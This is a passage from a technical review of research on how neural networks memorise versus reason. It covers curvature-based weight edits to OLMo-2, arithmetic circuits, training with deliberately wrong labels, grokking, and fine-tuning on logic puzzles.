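| PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

The drop in maths accuracy seems to come mostly from calculation errors. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The unedited model got the correct total of 260, but the edited model got 220. The benchmark scores fit this example, as the largest fall in the table is in multi-step arithmetic, where the edited model kept only 40% of its original accuracy.

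The evidence that logical reasoning improved is weaker. The gain on Boolean expressions was 12 questions out of 250, which may be chance. Merullo and colleagues also print an example in which the edited model corrects an error, evaluating "False or not (True) and False" as false. But the model wrongly grouped the terms as "(False or not (True)) and False" and then evaluated the bracket wrongly. Its answer was still right because "and False" makes the whole expression false whatever the bracket contains. Logical reasoning did at least survive the edit, which is enough for their argument.

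The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The trend is approximate because the ordering of fact types by frequency relies on a proxy from a related model. We would expect this trend from average curvature, because predicting few of the 20 million tokens will have required the name of a particular chief executive. Very common passages may survive the edit for the same reason. Both sizes of OLMo-2 could still continue "We the People of the United States" correctly afterwards, although this is verbatim recitation.

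BalancedSubnet suppressed most recitation of training passages and left arithmetic and factual recall nearly intact, so a model can stop reciting without losing its arithmetic. However, the edited model often responded to memorised prompts with nonsense such as "measure measure measure", and the method left 60% of the quotations untouched. BalancedSubnet may have learned to disrupt the output on prompts like those it trained on, without removing what the model had stored.

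Hong and colleagues' axis orders some of these tasks differently, with GSM8K at the reasoning end and PopQA at the memory end. After the curvature edit, the model kept 66% of its performance on GSM8K and 74% on PopQA, so by this measure word problems are slightly closer to recitation than factual recall is. The two results are compatible because the axis is an activation direction that separates types of question, while the edit tests how far a task depends on seldom-used weights. But the low-curvature components are clearly not the same axis in another form.

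Memorised and ordinary text both use the flattest and steepest directions in the same weight matrices, but to different degrees. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages did. These measurements do not support a November 2025 Ars Technica article's description of memorisation and reasoning as using "completely separate" pathways. Goodfire's own summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes a spectrum of abilities that mix memory and computation in different proportions.

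### Why arithmetic suffers

The model may have stored individual sums, as it stores facts, and lost them in the edit. It may instead calculate sums, but with components that only help with particular kinds of sum and therefore look flat on average. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found components of the second kind in Llama3-8B and three other models. They used activation patching to identify the circuit for two-number problems such as 226 − 68. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure. In the circuit's later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

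An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule. One neuron became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded to the size of one of the numbers, or to a pattern such as both numbers being odd. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the probability of a set of answers that includes 158, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a general algorithm.

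The two addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the size of the answer and one for its last digit, work in a similar way. A neuron that helps only with subtractions in a certain range will matter for very few tokens of ordinary text, so its average curvature will be low and the edit may well remove it.

A more unified account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as angles on several circles:

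number a → a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the position depends only on the last digit. For 36 + 59, the 6 gives 216 degrees and the 9 gives 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position for 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two numbers give 129.6 and 212.4. Their sum is 342 degrees, the position for 95. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14–18 combine them, and later layers convert the result into an answer.

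Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then inserted their fitted nine-term description of the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34, and inserting a standard nine-term summary of the activations raised it by 6.13. These results are good evidence that the model uses these angles to add. The description worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in additional ways.

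The two accounts are compatible, because one describes how activations encode numbers and the other what individual neurons do with them. The trigonometric account also suggests why an edit might damage addition without removing any stored sums. On the circle with T = 100, neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small distortion could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The other circles help correct such errors, but a calculation like this tolerates much less noise than a choice between "true" and "false".

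The edit seems more likely to have damaged the model's ability to calculate than to have erased memorised sums. The edited model still got 4 × 20 and 2 × 80 right but failed at 20 + 80 + 160, which it is unlikely to have memorised. But this is one example, and neither study of arithmetic examined OLMo-2. A direct test would compare neighbouring sums, such as 36 + 59 and 37 + 59. If the model had stored them separately, the edit should often remove one and spare the other, whereas if it calculates both with the same neurons, they should tend to fail together.

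### Images with wrong labels

Merullo and colleagues' image experiment is a clearer test because they knew exactly what the model had memorised. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, then trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on the set. The classifier could learn the random labels only by memorising each one.

Before the edit, the classifier gave the planted label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the researchers removed low-curvature components from the first and last layers, it gave the planted label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. It was now almost as accurate on the images with planted labels as on images it had never seen, which suggests that training on the wrong labels had hidden its ability to classify these images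 but had not destroyed it. Small transformers trained with wrong answers likewise still compute the correct answers internally after memorising the wrong ones. In this experiment, curvature worked better than SVD, which restored the true label for 58.9% of the images and barely improved accuracy on new ones.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea independently in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using image classifiers small enough that they could compute each layer's curvature without the K-FAC approximation. In one experiment they added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard training set. When they kept only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the classifier did almost as well as before on real images but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. Doing the same to the last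 layer did not separate performance on real images from recognition of the noise images at any setting.

In a second experiment, 10% of the real images were given wrong labels, and the result depended on which images were used to measure the curvature. With only correctly labelled images, the high-curvature directions across the whole network favoured the true labels. With a sample that included wrong labels, this separation between true and wrong labels broke down, although it survived in some individual layers. This is a serious limitation, because choosing only clean examples requires knowing in advance which ones the model has memorised.

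Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear model in which some features of the input predict the label and others are pure noise, or "barcodes", that the model can use to memorise individual examples. Deleting d barcode features lowers the expected error on new examples by

σ² d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the errors in the training labels, n is the number of examples and r is the number of useful features. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features, 100 barcodes and σ² = 1, the gain is 100/889, or about 0.11. This assumes that we can tell the two kinds of feature apart. If the barcodes have a variance of 1, a useful feature blends in with them when its own variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.32 here. An edit that removes the barcodes will then remove the weak but useful feature as well. Arithmetic in OLMo-2 may have been lost in much the same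 way.

They got encouraging results in a small test on transformers. They trained three-layer models to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The training used a limited set of rules and continued until the models had memorised the set and become worse at new rules. Removing low-curvature components from an MLP block made the models worse at the memorised rules, but recovered about half of the ability they had lost on new ones. The same edit to an attention block only harmed performance. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment on a large language model other than OLMo-2.

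### Memorised text and general language ability

Random labels and random noise are unusually easy to separate from everything else a model learns because, unlike natural text, they have nothing in common with it. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) compared random and natural text by training small language models on simple children's stories. In one version of the data, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times each. In another, the researchers attached random strings of tokens to 100 stories and repeated those. They then tried to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switch them off. One of their two methods worked well for the random strings but poorly for the stories. With both methods, removing the stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the random strings did.

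They argue that a model memorises natural text by building on the components it uses for language in general, and they prove for a simplified network that ordinary training favours this arrangement. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Zhang, Shang and Li compared how well two similar models predicted each token of a text that one of them had seen less. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of the tokens accounted for between 30% and 89% of the more exposed model's total advantage. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", for example, any competent model can predict "is", and only the number requires having seen the sentence. Recitation is therefore largely ordinary language prediction with a few stored details, so an edit can stop it without removing everything that produces the passage.

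The evidence against a separate store is stronger in image generators. *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that two methods for locating memorised images select weights in different layers, and concluded that removing a subset of weights cannot eliminate memorisation. Image generators differ a great deal from language models, but this result shows that an edit that works in one kind of network may not work in another.

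If ordinary training mixes memorisation with general ability, researchers can try to keep them apart during training. Ghosal and colleagues first trained one group of neurons only on repeated texts and another only on all other texts. The model learned more slowly, and removing the first group still made it worse because the remaining neurons had come to depend on that group. Their better method, MemSinks, trains a shared set of neurons on every text and also assigns each text its own small selection from a reserve pool. A text's reserve neurons are active whenever that text appears and mostly inactive otherwise, so later training is less likely to overwrite what they store. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

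The tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, and the models predicted new text about as well as normally trained ones. Some memorisation evidently remained in the shared neurons. The method requires labels that identify repeated copies of a text. It still worked when about 10% of these labels were wrong, but much less well at 50%, which could be a problem for web data full of near-copies.

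*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) also use low-curvature directions, but to add new information to a model. Both confine their changes to these directions to preserve the model's existing abilities. This is safer than deleting everything the directions already contain, because a small change in a low-curvature direction has little effect on the average loss. But the average can hide a large drop in a rarely used skill, as it did with OLMo-2's arithmetic, so a model edited this way also needs separate tests of such skills.

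## Evidence from small models trained with wrong answers

If researchers plant random wrong answers in the training data, such as 12 for 36 + 59, they know which answers a model must memorise. Because they choose which examples to corrupt at random, the corrupted and correct examples don't differ systematically in prompt length, vocabulary or the presence of numbers, which confound comparisons between benchmarks.

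One drawback is that researchers usually have to train a small model from scratch. The results also concern label memorisation, which may work differently from factual recall or verbatim recitation.

### Addition and two-step questions

Du and colleagues trained a 4-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 examples. They also trained an 8-layer transformer to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", using 6,400 questions and 4,000 sentences that each stated a single fact. Two of these facts were that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the model could reach "Helen" by combining them.

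In each task, 5% of the training answers were deliberately wrong (2,000 sums and 320 questions). Each digit of a planted sum differed from the digit in the same position in the true sum, so adding the numbers would not help the model produce the planted answer. For example, the planted answer to 3012 + 2473 was 7143 instead of 5485. By the end of training, both models reproduced the planted answers and answered new questions almost perfectly, so memorising 2,000 false sums had not noticeably harmed the ability to add.

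The models learned the true answers to the corrupted examples before the false ones. Early in training, the addition model answered 5485 to 3012 + 2473, although its training data always gave 7143. By step 4,000, it had seen each false answer about 200 times but gave the true answer to nearly all the corrupted sums. After step 5,000, it stopped giving the true answers and gave the false ones instead. The two-step model also learned true answers first, though it never gave the true answer to all the corrupted questions. Until memorisation began, the models' accuracy on the true answers to corrupted examples closely matched their accuracy on new examples. This relationship can also help predict the test accuracy of larger models.

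### The true answer inside the model

Du and colleagues tested whether the addition model stopped adding once it had memorised an item. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer and shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. At layer 2, the lens gave the true first digit of the answer for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the planted digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the last layer (counting from 0), the figures were about 0% and 100%. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the last layer would replace the true first digit, 5, with the planted 7.

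The 50% accuracy is well above guessing, since a model that always answered 5 would be right about 22% of the time. But a model could get half the first digits right by adding the thousands digits and ignoring any carry, so layer 2 may hold only part of the sum.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence that the model could still do these sums. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the true answer almost perfectly. Given "3012 + 2473 = 5", it would continue with 485, although training had paired this sum with the wrong answer, 7143, hundreds of times. Memorisation had changed how the model began its answer but left the rest of its method in place.

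The two-step model gave a similar result. A linear probe at layer 5 identified the true person for more than 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% by chance. The researchers also trained a larger network, with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, from scratch on addition. The logit lens again showed true answers in early layers and planted ones in later layers. The pattern is therefore not limited to very small networks, but these experiments do not show whether it occurs in a model already trained on ordinary text.

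### Whether memorised answers need the reasoning

A model could calculate the correct answer, 5485, but retrieve the planted answer, 7143, by a separate route that doesn't use the calculation. Du and colleagues tested for this by comparing the circuit that produces planted answers (the memorisation circuit) with the circuit that answers new questions (the reasoning circuit). To find each circuit, they estimated how much each connection between components contributes to the output and kept the connections that contribute most. In both tasks, most of the reasoning circuit was also part of the memorisation circuit.

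For addition, this overlap is weak evidence because the memorisation circuit included a very large share of the model's connections. A circuit containing 90% of the connections would contain about 90% of any randomly chosen circuit.

The two-step task allows a more direct test. A model has to identify Drew to work out that the answer is Helen, but it could recall a planted answer without identifying Drew. Du and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the intermediate person, removed the directions that the probes used, and repeated this until a new probe was less than 10% accurate. Removing these directions made planted answers considerably less likely, especially at layer 2, and harmed correct answers to new questions even more.

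One control removed only a single random direction, which is too lenient because a probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20 directions, and the procedure ran for up to three rounds. Removing as many random directions as the procedure did would show how much of the harm comes from losing the intermediate person and how much from general damage.

If the effect is specific, "Drew" probably helps the model recognise which question it is answering, and the model has learned to give the planted answer partly in response to that intermediate result. It still doesn't reason its way to the planted answer, since nothing about Drew implies the wrong person.

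Switching off attention heads in the addition model supports this reading. Some heads carry the thousands digits to the position where the answer begins, and others carry the hundreds digits. Disabling the first group severely damaged reasoning and harmed memorisation less. Disabling the second group harmed memorisation about as much as disabling the first, but hardly affected reasoning. The hundreds digits affect the first digit of a sum only through the carry, whereas a model needs all the digits to tell 3012 + 2473 from thousands of similar sums. Du and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves a memorised answer using many inputs and intermediate results together, rather than any single one.

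### Exceptions in existing neurons

The true answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the planted answer was 6108. Du and colleagues found the neuron that mattered most to the memorised wrong answer and compared its behaviour before and after memorisation. Both before and after, it was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, much like the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. For 3536 + 4028, however, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18, an exception to this general pattern.

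A few such exceptions can change an answer. Suppose four neurons each add 2 to the score for a first digit of 7, for a total of 8, and that 6 scores 5. If two of the neurons add only 0.2 for one sum, the score for 7 falls to 4.4 and the model outputs 6 as the first digit. For other sums in the same range, 7 still scores 8.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the final model's activations, one MLP layer at a time, with those from the earlier version. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced memorisation and left performance on new sums almost unchanged.

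The two abilities share neurons, but a researcher can still remove most of the memorisation without damaging the reasoning, because the dependence is mainly one-way. The exception for 3536 + 4028 relies on the general rule, which works without it. Deleting the neuron would be a poor way to remove the exception, because the model also relies on it for many other sums. Replacing the neuron's activation works better, but requires a copy of the model from before memorisation. Merullo and colleagues recovered the true labels in their image classifier without such a copy, by removing components of the weights.

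These results make it plausible that the activations for 3012 + 2473 would fall on the reasoning side of a direction that separates sums from factual questions, but Du and colleagues did not measure such a direction.

They also did not test models that write out their reasoning. Their experiment with the supplied digit suggests that written steps could make a model less likely to give a planted answer. A model that has written "3000 + 2000 = 5000" may continue to 5485, as the small model did when given the 5. But a model might equally memorise a false derivation along with the false answer.

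### Separate neurons for wrong answers

Other experiments have found much clearer separation. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 97, then 60 + 59 gives 22, because 119 − 97 = 22. They mostly analysed networks with a single hidden layer of neurons.

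In one experiment, 35% of the training answers were wrong. The network memorised them and still answered new questions almost perfectly. Its neurons fell into two groups according to how regularly their weights rose and fell as the input number increased. The researchers measured this regularity with the inverse participation ratio (IPR):

IPR = Σ |fₖ|⁴ / (Σ |fₖ|²)²

Here fₖ is the strength of frequency k in the neuron's weights. A neuron that uses only one frequency has an IPR of 1, and one that uses four equally has an IPR of 4/16, or 0.25. Adding on a circle requires regular waves, so neurons with a high IPR should do the adding.

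When Doshi and colleagues deleted the neurons with the lowest inverse participation ratio (IPR) first, the network no longer reproduced the wrong answers planted in its training data but could still do new sums. Deleting the neurons with the highest IPR first had the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that memorisation and generalisation rely on independent mechanisms, because each deletion harmed one ability and spared the other.

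In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a less clear division in similar networks. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, they recovered almost perfect addition by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Selecting whole neurons helped much less, so the correct rule and the wrong answers shared many neurons but occupied different frequencies within them. This method required knowing in advance that the solution is periodic, which a researcher would not know for most tasks.

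The number of layers may explain why these results differ from those of Du and colleagues. A network with one hidden layer adds its neurons' contributions straight into the output, so no later layer can override the correct sum. Memorisation therefore has to happen alongside the calculation, whereas in a deeper network it can happen afterwards. Both groups also report results for transformers, so establishing depth as the whole explanation would require further tests, such as training networks of several depths on the same corrupted sums.

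Doshi and colleagues also prevented the memorisation with either weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, or dropout, which switches off random neurons. At suitable strengths of either method, the network gave the true answers instead of the planted ones, so it scored about 65% on its training data and 100% on new sums.

### Grokking and the order of learning

In Du and colleagues' experiments, models learned the general method before memorising. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the reverse order in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of all divisions modulo 97, with no wrong answers. It learned the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving new ones until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

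Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the general method develops well before test accuracy jumps. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 by turning numbers into angles and combining the angles, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark found GPT-J does. The model first memorised its examples. It then built the general method alongside the memorised solution, which still caused errors on new sums, so test accuracy stayed low. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised solution and test accuracy jumped.

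Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, observed grokking on two-step questions similar to those of Du and colleagues. After about 14,000 training steps, their model had learned over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new questions had never exceeded 9.2%. Training for about 50 times as long brought that accuracy close to 100%. The model never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, because the layers that handle the second step of a question had no copy of them.

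The intermediate result plays a different role in the two studies. In Wang and colleagues' model, it was readable from a middle layer even before grokking, but changing the activations there had little effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had memorised direct links from questions to answers. In Du and colleagues' model, removing the intermediate person harmed memorised answers too. A likely reason is that a model that learns to reason first can use intermediate results when it memorises exceptions, while a model that memorises first has to do so without them.

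This reason is tentative because the two groups intervened in different ways and only Du and colleagues planted wrong answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also reports that, on questions built from familiar facts, models follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking. The models were transformers whose layers share weights, so the result does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, but it gives a reason not to assume that every model begins with direct links.

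Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network would switch from a memorised solution that already fits its training data to a general one. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours the circuit that gives the strongest answers for a given size of weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as examples are added, while a general method needs about the same size of weights however many there are. Above some critical amount of data, the general method needs smaller weights to give equally strong answers, so training favours it. They predicted from this theory that a network could also regress from perfect to low test accuracy, and they confirmed this.

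For two-step questions, Wang and colleagues compare memorisation with reasoning by counting the facts a model must store. With 1,000 single facts and 7,200 training questions that combine them, memorising everything takes 8,200 entries, while reasoning takes at most 2,000, one copy of each fact for the first step and one for the second. With 18,000 questions, memorising takes 19,000 entries, but the limit for reasoning stays at 2,000. At that ratio of 18 questions per fact, their model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished learning the training data.

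Efficiency explains which solution survives, but the order in which solutions appear also depends on how quickly the network finds each one. Wang and colleagues attribute this speed to the ratio of questions to facts, but the share of all possible questions that training covers better fits both their results and those of Du and colleagues. The model trained by Du and colleagues reasoned first, although its two-step data had a ratio of 8, close to the 7.2 that produced a long delay for Wang and colleagues. Each fact in the data of Wang and colleagues can begin about 19 two-step questions, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of possible questions and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%.

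| Study | Task | Share of possible questions in training | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | 30% | Memorisation |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-step questions, ratio 7.2 | About 38% | Memorisation |
| Power and colleagues | Division modulo 97 | 50% | Memorisation |
| Du and colleagues | Two-step questions | 80% | Reasoning |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-step questions, ratio 18 | About 95% | Nearly together |
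| Du and colleagues | Four-digit addition | 0.25% | Reasoning |

Power and colleagues likewise found that the delay shrinks as the share of examples used for training grows. Four-digit addition is the exception, probably because of how the model receives the numbers. In the modular tasks, every number is a separate symbol, and the symbols don't show that 36 and 37 are neighbours. Four-digit addition uses the same ten digits for all numbers, so 40,000 sums include many examples of adding each pair of digits.

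The training procedure also matters. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, changing the size of the initial weights can produce or eliminate grokking. Liu and Lu found that their networks learned wrong answers slightly before correct ones, which they attribute to computing every update from the whole training set. Wrong examples can then affect each update more than correct ones. Du and colleagues used smaller batches, of 2,048 examples for addition and 512 for two-step questions. Their finding that memorisation builds on reasoning may therefore hold only where the data and training let the model find the general method early.

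### Passages injected into pretrained models

Large language models learn a great deal of grammar and common knowledge before they process most of their training text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied how such a model memorises a passage word for word. They took partly trained models from Pythia, an open family with public training data, and trained two copies of each further, one on the original data and one on the same data with new passages inserted. Comparing the copies shows what the inserted passages changed.

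Models that were further into their training memorised longer stretches of the passages. They also memorised ordinary text better than the same text with its tokens shuffled, with one exception among the checkpoints tested. If a model stored each passage under a unique label, shuffled text should be at least as easy to memorise, because its combinations of tokens are unusual. A single exposure to an ordinary passage had less effect when the training batches were larger. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage at its peak and about 5 of a shuffled one. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so a single exposure would probably have had even less effect there.

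Huang and colleagues then examined 2,000 recited tokens in the 160-million-parameter model. The copy that had never seen the passages predicted about a quarter of them correctly, so those tokens needed no memory of the passage. For the others, the researchers patched activations from the exposed copy into the unexposed one, to see whether the unexposed copy's own components could finish the job. For an MLP layer, they calculated

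R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

where p is how often the unexposed copy produces the memorised token. For p_out it receives the exposed layer's output, for p_in only that layer's input, and for p_none neither, though it receives the surrounding activations in all three cases. If the three values are 60%, 40% and 10%, R is 30/50, or 0.6. The unexposed layer then achieves 60% of the exposed layer's effect with weights that never learned the passage.

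R was above 0.5 in most layers, and Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation is intertwined with general language ability. Some of this similarity was inevitable, because the two copies began with identical weights and trained on almost identical data. The drop in R to about 0.3 in a few early layers may be more informative, because it suggests that these layers store more of the passage. The patches seldom made the unexposed copy produce more than one or two memorised tokens in a row, so no single set of activations contained the whole passage.

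More recent work makes recitation look easier to isolate. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how each part of several Pythia models came to memorise particular passages. In the 1-billion-parameter model, setting a very small number of influential weights to zero eliminated nearly all exact recitation of the 64 passages studied and only slightly worsened predictions of other text. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could be enough.

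But Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same passages they tested, and they required the model to reproduce 32 tokens exactly. Huang and colleagues show why this can be misleading. After two earlier methods had supposedly removed memorised passages from a small model, the original prompts still fully recovered 22% of them, and slightly altered prompts recovered 56%. The few weights that Eichin and colleagues removed may be needed to start reciting a passage without containing it.

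Their results also complicate the question of order, because much of the memorisation in the 1-billion-parameter model happened within the first 10,000 training steps, while the model was still learning basic grammar. Passages that appeared more than five times in the data needed those repetitions because other training text kept overwriting them. Other text hardly affected the rarer memorised passages, because the weight changes that stored them were nearly at right angles to the changes it produced. Memorising these rarer passages may be largely independent of general ability, even if memorising the planted sums of Du and colleagues is not.

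Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to wrong labels. Researchers could test this on larger models with *Hubble* (2025), a set of open 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models built for research on memorisation. Because the training data are public, they could check that a planted answer appeared nowhere else in the data, then train further copies of the models with and without that answer.

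## What supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples teaches

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example answers that the model learns to reproduce token by token. A developer who wants better arithmetic might train a model on worked solutions such as "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95". The model can give this text a high probability either by learning to carry or by memorising the text. Both satisfy the training objective, so the difference shows up only on problems the model wasn't trained on.

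The three accounts of how reasoning and memorisation relate imply different effects of this training. If the two lie at opposite ends of one axis, the model's representation of a problem should move towards the memorisation end as the model memorises it. If they are independent, the model could both store solutions and improve its reasoning. If memorised answers depend on the same intermediate results as reasoned ones, the model should still compute those results for problems it has memorised.

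### Knights and knaves

In one puzzle that Xie and colleagues used, Oliver claims that he is a knight, who always tells the truth, and that Jacob is a knave, who always lies. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. Suppose Oliver were a knave. Jacob's claim would then be false if Jacob were a knight and true if Jacob were a knave, and neither is allowed. Oliver must therefore be a knight, and his own claim makes Jacob a knave. In the altered version, Oliver claims that both of them are knights. The same argument shows that Oliver is a knight, but his claim now makes Jacob a knight too, so a model that has only stored the first answer will get the second puzzle wrong.

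Xie and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each number of people in the puzzle, from two to eight, usually on 1,000 puzzles. They trained Llama3-8B for 50 passes through its puzzles and GPT-4o-mini for five. Some copies were trained on answers alone, and others on answers with worked steps. These models are now old. Even in 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles without special training, while the next best model solved 11%.

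Both models memorised many training puzzles, with memorisation scores of around 50% on the eight-person ones, and both also got better at new puzzles. During training, the memorisation score rose even though the models failed on a smaller share of their solved puzzles when those were altered. This is possible because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. If accuracy on the training puzzles rises from 20% to 90% while that share falls from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although the model's solutions have become more robust.

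The clearest result came from training GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers. Its success rate on new eight-person puzzles rose from almost zero to 52%, and it solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Guessing all eight roles succeeds once in 256 attempts, and there are roughly 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so neither guessing nor stored answers can explain this result.

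The result shows that training on answers alone can do more than store them, and that memorisation need not displace reasoning in the model as a whole. Reasoning and memorisation could still lie on a single axis, because each input has its own position on it. Training puzzles could move towards the memorisation end while new ones stay at the reasoning end. The result also doesn't establish that the models learned a fully general method, and Xie and colleagues ask whether they learned shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles.

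### Looking for memorisation inside the model

Xie and colleagues also tested whether Llama3-8B's activations show which puzzles it has memorised. They took the training puzzles that the model solved and sorted them by whether it still solved an altered version. They then trained a linear classifier to predict this from the activations. On held-out three-person puzzles, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.70 with activations from the best layer, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that used features such as the puzzle's words and length. Activations from the model before fine-tuning were less informative.

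An AUROC of 0.70 is far below the nearly perfect separation that Nabi found between mathematics problems and factual questions. Most of that separation disappears when the puzzles share a topic and format and the labels depend on what the model did instead of the type of question. This counts against a strong linear signal for memorisation in this model. However, the labels are noisy, because a model can fail an altered puzzle through an ordinary mistake, and averaging the activations over the whole question may have blurred the signal.

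A second probe tested whether the model represents the solution. The researchers added a true or false conclusion to each puzzle, such as "Oliver is a knight", and trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell true from false. In copies of Llama3-8B trained only on answers, accuracy was nearly perfect around layers 14 and 15, while it was usually below 90% in the original model. But they measured accuracy on the same 400 statements used to fit the classifier. With 4,096 coordinates per activation, a linear classifier can in principle fit almost any labelling of 400 examples. The gap between the two models is still suggestive, because the classifier had the same number of parameters in both cases.

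### Training on wrong answers and wrong steps

Xie and colleagues tested what a model could learn from bad examples by swapping the roles of a random number of characters in each training answer, from one character to all of them. Llama3-8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong. They suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. If each number of swaps is equally likely, though, an average of three roles in a five-person puzzle are wrong and only two are correct.

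Some of the improvement may have come from learning to assign one role to each person. Assigning the roles at random would solve a quarter of two-person puzzles, and Llama3-8B started with very low accuracy. GPT-4o-mini had less to gain, since it already solved 63% of two-person puzzles. When it was trained on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, it did not improve, and it became worse at easier puzzles. It improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

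GPT-4o-mini also learned from worked solutions with faulty steps. Replacing one step in every solution slowed its progress, and shuffling the steps slowed it more, but accuracy on new puzzles still rose. The model may have learned mainly from the final answers, which were correct. So if a model improves after training on worked solutions, that is weak evidence that it has adopted the method those solutions use.

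### Accuracy before memorisation

*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2024) examines how well a model solves a training problem before it memorises the solution, which here means being able to recite it nearly verbatim. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The training solution computes 24 for May and then a total of 72. A model that reaches 72 in its own words has probably worked the problem out, while one that can only reproduce the training solution may have stored it.

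They measured it with perplexity, which is low when the model gives the training solution a high probability:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × log probability of the solution)

where n is the number of tokens in the solution. Once perplexity falls to a chosen threshold, the example counts as memorised and its accuracy no longer contributes. The accuracy before memorisation is then

min(best accuracy while not memorised, current accuracy)

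Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts after the first pass through the data, 70% after the second and 100% after the third, by which time it has memorised the solution. Its accuracy before memorisation is 70%. The second term in the formula matters only if the model later gets worse at the problem.

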